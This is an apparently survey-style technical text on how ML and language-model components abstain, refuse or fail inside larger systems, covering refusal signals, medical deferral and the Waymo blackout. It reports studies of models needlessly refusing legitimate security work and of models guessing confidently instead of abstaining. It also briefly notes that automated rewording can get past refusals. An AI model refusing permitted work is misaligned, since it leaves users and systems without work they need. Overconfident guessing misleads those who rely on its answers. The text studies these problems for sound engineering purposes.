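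Detectors without non-maximum suppression do a fixed amount of work, but they can still pass false detections to a tracker. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin. Image changes too small for people to see did not affect the detectors' speed, but they increased the total time with a common tracker by 9–47%. Under these changes, four of the five tracker configurations missed no 33 ms deadlines. The fifth missed some even under the weakest attack, because it includes a slow step that does not depend on the number of detections. Most of the trackers missed deadlines persistently only when the image changes were much larger. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detector and a way to alter images between the camera and the computer. The tests did not include attacks with physical objects.

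One defence is to train the detector to ignore the false objects. Wang and colleagues did this for detectors that use non-maximum suppression, and raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second on a Jetson Orin NX. Another defence is to limit how many items a stage accepts. The limit has to come before the slow step, because capping the final list at 300 boxes does not shorten the suppression that produced it.

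Such limits can delete real objects. In the *TrackFlood* tests, limiting the tracker to ten detections per image reduced one system's slowdown from 8% to 1%, but admitted only 42% of the detections on ordinary images. A limit of 40 admitted 97% but left a slowdown of 7%. In another system covered by the survey, defences against overload either made processing far slower or discarded 96.7% of the data. A defence against late answers can therefore create silent omissions, even without an attack, unless it reports to the planner that it has discarded something.

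## Refusals and non-answers from language models inside larger systems

A language model inside a larger system usually has a narrow task. It may sort messages into categories, extract the date and guests from an email, grade another model's answer or choose the next tool to run, such as a web search. The program that reads the reply may be written to handle only a single word, but the model can return any text, including half a sentence, or no text.

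### How providers signal a missing answer

Developers usually send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The response contains a status code, the text and a field giving the reason the model stopped writing. A status of 200 means the request succeeded, and 400 or above means an error. The signals in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* for the Claude models, OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* for the GPT models, and Google's *Safety settings* for Gemini.

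| Non-answer | Signal | What a careless program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | Anthropic: none, it is ordinary text | An apology instead of a label |
| Refusal signalled by the interface | Anthropic: status 200 with the stop reason "refusal". OpenAI: a separate "refusal" field | Empty text |
| Block by a separate filter | Google: status 400 with a code such as "safety". OpenAI: the finish reason "content_filter" | An error, or part of an answer |
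| Truncated text | Anthropic: "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded". OpenAI: "length" | The first part of an answer |
| Empty text | Anthropic: "end_turn", the same as for a normal answer | Empty text |
| Wrong format | None | Text it cannot interpret, or misinterprets |
| "I don't know" | None, unless the format has a value for it | Ordinary text |
| Timeout | No response | Nothing, until its own time limit expires |

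Monitoring built for one provider can miss refusals from another. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals do not show up in error rates because they return with status 200. In a batch job, a refused item counts as "succeeded". Google's blocks raise an error, but so does a badly formed request, so a developer may mistake a block for a bug. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* describes another interface, in which a blocked reply has no content field and a blocked prompt returns no list of replies. Software that replaces missing fields with empty text would hide both. Developers may also be unable to find out why a prompt was blocked, since Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* includes a code for prompts blocked for an unspecified reason.

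A model can also refuse after writing part of its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. Otherwise, a program extracting names from a document might store two of the five names and treat the list as complete.

Providers also add new stop reasons. Strands Agents, a framework for building software agents, lists 16 and allows any others. One of Anthropic's code samples treats every reason it does not list as a normal answer. It is safer to list the reasons that mean an answer is complete and treat output with any other reason as missing.

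### A threat that passes as safe

Suppose a company uses a model to screen messages to its staff. It instructs the model to reply "threat" or "safe", and a short program handles the reply:

```
reply = ask_model(message)
if "threat" in reply.lower():
    hold(message)
else:
    deliver(message)
```

The program fails as follows:

1. Someone sends a message describing in detail how they will hurt an employee.
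2. The model refuses to process it and replies, "I can't help with violent content."
3. The program searches the reply for the word "threat" and does not find it.
4. The program delivers the message and logs it as safe.

If the interface signals the refusal instead, the program searches an empty text and still delivers the message. If the model writes "I can't help with threats", the program holds the message, but only by luck. A team that tests the program with only that refusal would wrongly conclude that it handles refusals well.

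The model declared that it was not answering, and the program turned this into a silent omission. An explicit "unanswered" value prevents that:

```
reply = ask_model(message)
result = "unanswered"
if reply.complete and reply.text in ("threat", "safe"):
    result = reply.text

if result == "safe":
    deliver(message)
elif result == "threat":
    hold_and_alert(message)
else:
    hold_for_review(message)
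```

The result starts as "unanswered" and changes only if the model finishes normally with exactly one of the two labels, so the program now delivers a message only when the model has labeled it safe. Truncated replies and wrong formats also leave the result "unanswered", as do timeouts if `ask_model` reports them as incomplete replies.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, 50 of them threats. The model refuses to classify 10 of the threats, along with 40 harmless messages that quote crime reports. It correctly labels 38 of the remaining 40 threats and raises no false alarms.

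| | Original program | With "unanswered" |
|---|---|---|
| Threats delivered as safe | 12 | 2 |
| Threats held | 38 | 48 |
| Harmless messages held for review | 0 | 40 |

The model refuses 0.5% of messages, but those refusals cause 10 of the 12 missed threats. One in five refused messages is a threat, compared with about one in 250 of the rest.

Holding unanswered messages works here because a short delay does little harm. On a crisis line, a model might refuse to answer a message about suicide, and holding that message in an ordinary review queue could be fatal, so it should go straight to a person.

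A strict output format removes some non-answers but can create wrong answers. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes the reply match a format that the developer defines. If the format allows only "threat" and "safe", the model must return one of them even when the message is garbled. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the format, and suggests instructing it to return an empty value then. The developer could add "cannot tell" as a third label, but the program would still need its own "unanswered" value for cases where a filter stops the model before it returns a label.

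### Needless refusals in security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of legitimate requests, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The study's software searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. It also counted vague advice without usable detail as a refusal, which raises the figures somewhat.

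The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none to analyse logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

Students who said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, got more refusals (21.8%, against 11.6% for other prompts). They may have mentioned permission mainly when a request looked suspicious. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may come from asking a second time. Prompts that combined a claim of permission with words such as "exploit" had a 50% refusal rate, but judging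 by the paper's other percentages, there were only about ten of them.

A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an automated agent may instead fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that it has finished. They did not test agents, but the risk is plausible, particularly because developers often start an agent's instructions by stating that it has permission.

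Anthropic's current documentation suggests that the problem persists. The company acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger its "cyber" refusals. It charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026, and "cyber" is not one of those categories.

### Why a refusal differs from low confidence

A confidence threshold withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. A refusal often depends on the subject instead, so a model may refuse a message it could have classified correctly. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only suspicious words and claims of permission scored 0.572. Refused prompts also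 tended to resemble one another.

Refusals are therefore concentrated in the material that some systems are built to handle. A system that screens messages for threats is most likely to get no answer about the most violent ones. Google always blocks content that endangers child safety, and developers cannot switch this filter off. A child-protection charity that used Gemini to sort reports of abuse would probably receive errors on some of the most serious ones.

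Google's adjustable filters, which are off by default, block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes something worse. A stricter setting therefore may not block the worst material first.

Harmless details of a prompt can cause refusals too. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. On recent Claude models, a field called "reasoning" in the output format can lead to a refusal, because Anthropic restricts requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.

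A refusal can also affect later inputs. According to Anthropic, continuing a conversation after a refusal leads to more refusals unless the developer removes or rephrases the request that caused it. If a program screens a day's messages in one long conversation, a refusal triggered by one violent message could leave every later message unscreened.

Switching to a new model can change which inputs are refused, even if the team changes nothing else. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a stronger model may refuse messages that a weaker one labelled correctly. A team can detect these changes by keeping a fixed set of dangerous inputs, running it before every update and counting refusals separately from wrong labels.

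### Answering instead of abstaining

An "unanswered" value does not help if the model guesses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some lacked essential information, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog that stated the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rested on false assumptions, were matters of opinion or had no known answer. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics problems.

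The main measure was how often models abstained on such questions, with abstention including asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical dataset. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, which is dangerous when the next program reads only the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal indication that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

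A language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models are unreliable. The tested models are also old now.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that much of this guessing results from how benchmarks are scored. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and an abstention earns nothing. A model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule. For a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. Developers choose between models partly on these scores, which favours models that guess.

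OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points for a wrong answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

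In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

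| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones. All four models would still look worse with the check on an ordinary accuracy ranking.

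The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, which improved scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was one point. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A developer who only tells a model that mistakes are heavily penalized can therefore expect it to keep guessing too often.

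The habit continued in at least one later model. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 achieved a record 57% accuracy on a knowledge benchmark but had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and did not fully answer roughly 6%.

Some systems check the evidence in a separate step before they answer. The biomedical pipeline in *Knowing When Not to Answer* splits a question into conditions and compares each with sentences from a research abstract. It can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", where "maybe" is a judgement about the evidence. When its confidence is low, it abstains and gives no answer.

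These rules can still produce a "yes" from incomplete evidence. The pipeline answers "yes" if the abstract supports at least one essential condition and contradicts none, and it takes its confidence from the clearest condition. Suppose the question is whether a drug reduces deaths in children, and the abstract shows that it reduces deaths but does not mention children. The pipeline would answer "yes" with high confidence, but a doctor needs to know that the abstract had no evidence about children.

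### Stopping partway through reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and it may go wrong early. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let it abstain at any point along the way. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text written so far, and let $r$ be the value of the fallback on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. The model stops as soon as

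$$V_t < r.$$

If passing the problem to a stronger model is worth 0.4, for example, the first model should continue at a 60% chance of success and stop when a mistake cuts that chance to 20%. To estimate $V_t$, Davidov and colleagues trained a small network on the model's internal activations at every step, labelled by whether the final answer was right.

In tests on difficult mathematics problems, Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% when it answered everything. When it used the method to abstain on 90% of the problems, it solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other methods. However, it then gave only 64 right answers per 1,000 problems, compared with 160 without abstention. The method therefore suits systems with a good fallback for the problems the model skips.

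The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.3 and the current chance of success is 0.25, but the next step will raise it to 0.5 or cut it to zero with equal probability. Stopping now is worth 0.3. Taking one more step and then deciding is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.4.$$

In a system with a deadline, abstaining early leaves more time for the fallback. But the method needs access to the model's internal activations, which most customers of a commercial provider do not have.

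### Retries, second models and reviewers

The right response depends on why the answer is missing. After a timeout or a server error, sending the same request again often works. A truncated answer needs a higher length limit. For an empty reply, Anthropic recommends adding a new instruction to continue, since resending the same conversation will not help.

According to Anthropic, retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal. Rewording the request can help when a harmless phrase caused the refusal, but a program that automatically rewords requests until the model complies can also defeat safeguards.

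Passing a refused request to a second model is more promising. Anthropic can do this automatically, using either another Claude model or up to three models that the developer names. The response identifies the model that answered. Teams should record this and measure the fallback model's accuracy separately, because it may be weaker. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may also send later requests in the same conversation, including harmless ones, straight to the fallback model.

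A second model helps less the more its refusals overlap with the first model's. In the competition data, Claude refused 19.5% of requests and Llama refused 6.6%. Both would refuse about 1.3% of requests if their refusals were independent, and 6.6% if Claude refused everything that Llama did. Refusals depend on the subject, so the true overlap is probably higher than 1.3%.

The fallback can also fail if the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, in which case Anthropic returns the original refusal. An organised campaign of violent messages could cause enough refusals to exhaust that limit, leaving the remaining messages unanswered. The program therefore still needs its "unanswered" value, and often a person to read the messages that both models refused.

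### The case for refusing

Someone who asks how a malicious program works may be a student defending a network or a criminal attacking one, and the provider cannot easily tell which. If helping a defender does 10 units of good and helping an attacker does 1,000 units of harm, refusing is better whenever more than about 1% of the people asking are attackers, even if nearly everyone refused is honest.

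Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, accept that models need to refuse some requests but criticise bans on whole topics, which obstruct defenders and which attackers can evade by disguising a request or splitting it into parts. They propose judging a request's technical content by its contribution to an attack, its risk, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The framework gives little weight to users' claims that they have permission, which is reasonable because an attacker can make the same claim, but this does not justify refusing more often when a user makes one.

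Judging by content also supports treating a classifier differently from a chatbot. A detailed explanation of an attack could help a criminal, but the single word "threat" reveals almost nothing. If answering an attacker did only 1 unit of harm in the example, refusing would be better only when more than 91% of the people asking were attackers. One-word answers can still do harm, because an attacker could submit hundreds of versions of a malicious program and keep the one that the model labels "safe".

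## Handing the unanswered case to a person

When a component abstains, someone else has to do the work, who may be a doctor, a content moderator or a remote operator watching through a car's cameras. The safety of the handover depends on whether that person has enough time, information and skill. Chow's rule doesn't account for any of these, because it assigns the same penalty to every rejection.

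### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to allow for the strengths and weaknesses of whoever receives its unanswered cases. Their model either makes a prediction or returns PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker such as a doctor answers, possibly using information that the model lacks. If $s$ is 1 for a PASS and 0 for a prediction, the loss on one case is

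$$(1-s)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_M) + s\,\ell(y,\hat{y}_D),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error, $y$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}_M$ is the model's answer and $\hat{y}_D$ is the decision-maker's. Training a model to minimise this loss is called *learning to defer*. A fixed rejection cost replaces $\ell(y,\hat{y}_D)$ with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, for instance because the doctor is always right.

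For example, a model may be bad at recognising melanoma without pigment. If the penalty for abstaining is fixed, the model will pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 skin lesions, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy on each type.

| Type of lesion | Cases | Model right | Doctor right |
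|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 95% | 90% |
| Melanoma without pigment | 100 | 70% | 60% |
| Rare, but the doctor's speciality | 100 | 85% | 98% |

The model alone gets 915 cases right, and the doctor alone gets 878. With a fixed rejection cost of 0.2, the model hands over only the melanomas, and together they get 905 right. If the model instead hands over only the cases where the doctor is more accurate, they get 928 right, more than either does alone.

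For this to happen, the person must be more accurate than the model on the cases the model hands over, and the model must be more accurate than the person on the cases it keeps. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether either condition holds. The doctor in the example is less accurate than the model overall but still worth consulting.

The simplest version of learning to defer puts two thresholds on an existing model's score and defers every case between them to a person. It treats two lesions with the same score alike, even if the doctor reviewing them is good at diagnosing one and bad at diagnosing the other. A more flexible version also uses the input to decide when to defer, so it can learn which kinds of lesion the doctor diagnoses poorly.

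Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, and found that deferral could still make the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. They used simulations because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. A simulated doctor doesn't get tired or fall behind, so this is weaker evidence than a trial in a clinic. The method also needs a realistic estimate of the person's accuracy, which the environmental case study described earlier lacked.

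### Which cases reach the reviewer

Real-world evaluations of deferral in medicine usually start by checking whether the model defers on the cases it would get wrong. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* examined software that reads retinal scans of people with wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The software estimates the probability that a patient needs an injection in the eye. When that probability was between 20% and 80%, it gave no recommendation and a person reviewed the scan.

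This rule deferred 89 of 412 examinations to a reviewer, including 36 of the 61 that the software would have got wrong. The software was right on 92.3% of the rest. But the published percentages imply that 20 of the 25 errors that were not deferred were missed cases of active disease.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a model on images of the digestive tract under a change in resolution. When the model answered only the 25% of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. However, it found only 61.1% of the abnormal cases among those it answered. The published rates also imply that nearly one in five of the cases it called normal was abnormal. These figures cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases.

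*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulated referrals to a dermatologist. The table compares the three studies. The last column is calculated from their published results.

| Study | Cases passed on | Accuracy on the rest | Model's accuracy on cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 21.6% | 92.3% | 60% |
| Digestive tract | 75% | 85.2% | 63% |
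| Skin lesions | 10% | 95.1% | 68% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 98.2% | 69% |

The last column also gives the accuracy a reviewer has to beat for the handover to help. Most specialists probably can, but blurred or borderline images are hard for people too. A doctor who is right about 90% of all patients may be right about a much smaller share of those a model passes on, so teams should measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases.

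### Ungradable eye scans in Thailand

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happens when the people who should take over are scarce. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and getting a specialist's reading of an eye photograph could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

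Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality in order to protect its accuracy. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to the 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed no disease, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them.

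The system was attractive because specialists were scarce, but that shortage also made its abstentions hard to handle. Thailand's goal was to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. If the system sent a fifth of them to a specialist, it would create 540,000 visits a year, or about 11 per specialist every working day. Some patients would also not make the second trip and so would not be screened at all.

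In the study described in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the researchers changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed each ungradable image, along with the patient's records, before anyone had to travel. This takes less of a specialist's time than a visit and spares patients unnecessary journeys.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, had specialists check every image as a safety measure. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected in Thai screening. Because that range is so wide, some clinics will be badly short of specialists if a health service hires enough for the average rejection rate.

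### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city and designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some sent a remote agent a request to confirm that they could go, and waited at the intersection until somebody answered.

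Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable problems with dark signals for the first few hours, but then the requests began to pile up. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. The table combines the two accounts with the start time from Smart Cities Dive.

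| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a stalled Waymo car blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
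| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called Waymo about that car is still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

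City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but the surge in requests from the cars slowed it down too.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city acknowledges it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the outage. It also believes its count is too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

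Some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo's explanation is the backlog of requests, but that can't easily account for the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge.

Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative conceded that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

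Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In effect, Waymo has lowered the confidence a car needs to cross a dark signal when many other cars face the same problem. Each crossing may be slightly riskier without a human check, but the streets are less likely to fill with waiting cars. This seems a reasonable trade if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo believes.

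The change helps only with blackouts. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes gridlock after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. The mayor largely blamed Waymo's cars and, in a letter to the state, cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked properly. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo had paused service again, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets.

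### How a queue builds up

Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote operators who need 30 seconds for each request. Together, they can answer 40 requests a minute, or 2,400 an hour. On a normal day each car makes one request an hour, so the operators are busy less than half the time.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car makes six requests an hour. That is 100 a minute, or 60 more than the operators can answer. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and the operators answer $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ minutes and the wait for a new request are

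$$B = (\lambda-\mu)\,t \quad \text{and} \quad W = \frac{B}{\mu}.$$

After ten minutes the backlog is 600 requests, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes.

This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. If waiting cars make no new requests, the backlog is only about 380 after ten minutes and levels off at 600, when the 400 cars still driving make exactly as many requests as the operators can answer. The true backlog could be larger, because a waiting car can block others, which then also need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith suggests that operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

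Abstentions often share a cause, so they arrive together. On a normal day, the cars in this example make about 17 requests a minute. If the requests were independent, fewer than one minute in a million would bring more than 40, and 20 operators would seem like plenty. But a blackout makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. Similarly, a dark room in an eye clinic spoils many photographs in a row, and a wave of violent messages can make a language model refuse many of them within an hour. Managers therefore need enough reviewers for the worst hour they can foresee.

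The example has 50 cars for each operator, close to Waymo's own ratio. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Not all of those cars are on the road at once, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to give the ratio for its operating fleet. In January, the company also refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later.

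The company in the example would need 50 operators to keep up with six requests per car per hour, or it would have to cut the time per request to 12 seconds. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. If marking the blackout area brought the rate back to one per car per hour, 20 operators could clear a backlog of 600 in less than half an hour. They should also answer the most urgent requests first, such as one from a car blocking an ambulance, since moving one request to the front of the queue hardly delays the others.

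A manager who waits for complaints will act too late, because a backlog of 80 requests, which means a two-minute wait, builds up in 80 seconds. This is a good reason for an automatic alert like Waymo's, provided someone is ready to act on it. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. Even then, cars already on the road had to park or return to a depot, and reports to the city continued for hours.

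Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Adding human operators in proportion to cars would not be enough. With 2,000 cars and 40 operators, the wait in the example would still be 15 minutes, but twice as many cars would be blocking the same streets.

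### Reviewers who give the wrong answer

A quick reply can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

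The car correctly stopped and requested help, but the handover made the situation more dangerous. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent made the mistake. Waymo's agents answer individual requests rather than watching the cars continuously, so they have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. An agent who can't tell what is happening should be able to answer "unsure", and the car should then stay where it is if that is safe.

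Habit is another possible cause of wrong answers. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests to proceed, of which 990 should be approved. An agent who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time but misses all ten requests that should be refused. A careful agent might catch nine of those ten but wrongly refuse 30 others, for an accuracy of 96.9%. A manager who ranks agents by accuracy or speed will therefore reward the careless one.

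Attention also fades when a person has little to do, as with the distracted operator in the Uber crash in Tempe. Remote agents and radiologists have to respond to each case, which keeps them more involved than someone who only watches, but they can start responding out of habit when nearly every response is the same.

A manager can check for this by adding test cases to the queue, such as recordings where the right answer is known to be "no". If one request in 20 is a test, an agent who handles 400 requests in a shift will see 20 tests, and an agent who approves everything will fail them all. The tests also give agents practice in refusing. In the queue example, they would use 5% of the operators' time, so the software should stop sending them as soon as real requests begin to pile up.

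## Writing the fallback into a component's specification

When nobody can answer in time, the system has to handle a missing output by itself, so its designers have to decide in advance how. Hong and colleagues explain that analysts using STPA turn each hazard into a *constraint*, a condition that prevents the hazard as long as it holds. If the hazard is a vehicle driving at full speed without knowing whether the road is clear, the constraint is that it must not do so for longer than is safe. To make this testable, the specification has to state how the planner recognises a missing output, how long it may continue without an output, and what it does during that time and afterwards.

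Component requirements often contain a different kind of number. Salay and colleagues quote a sample claim from another safety case that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. They point out that the argument never connects this figure to the vehicle's crash rate. The detector could be failing on isolated images, or on every image of some intersections.

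### Status values

An ordinary list of detections can be empty for several reasons that call for different reactions. The specification can require a status value to separate them:

| Status | Meaning | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | The detector examined the area and found no object | Drives on |
| Abstained | The detector examined the area but could not judge it | Slows down and waits for a better image |
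| Stale | The newest result is older than a set age | Keeps the old objects, allows for their movement and slows down |
| Faulty | The camera, processor or software has broken down | Switches to a backup or stops |

The planner has to determine "stale" from the image's capture time, because a crashed detector cannot send a warning. Before the first message arrives, the status should be "faulty", never "nothing there". Giving each part of the scene its own status also helps, because otherwise glare in one corner of the image would make the detector abstain on the whole road.

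Engineers can test each row by sending the status to the planner and checking how it responds. But if the model misses a pedestrian, the status will be "nothing there". The specification should count this as a wrong answer, so that the limit on errors covers it.

### The longest permitted gap

Suppose a robot vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s². Its detector has a range of 40 metres, and the brakes act 0.3 seconds after the planner's command. In the worst case, a stationary obstacle comes into range just as the detector falls silent. With range $R$, speed $v$, braking $a$ and actuation time $t_a$, the longest silence after which the robot can still stop is

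$$g = \frac{R - v^2/(2a)}{v} - t_a = \frac{40 - 18.75}{15} - 0.3 \approx 1.1 \text{ seconds},$$

or 11 frames at ten per second. The result changes quickly with the conditions:

| Conditions | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Range (m) | Permitted gap (s) | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 15 | 6 | 40 | 1.12 | 11 |
| Dry, slower | 10 | 6 | 40 | 2.87 | 28 |
| Dry, faster | 18 | 6 | 40 | 0.42 | 4 |
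| Dry, faster still | 20 | 6 | 40 | 0.03 | 0 |
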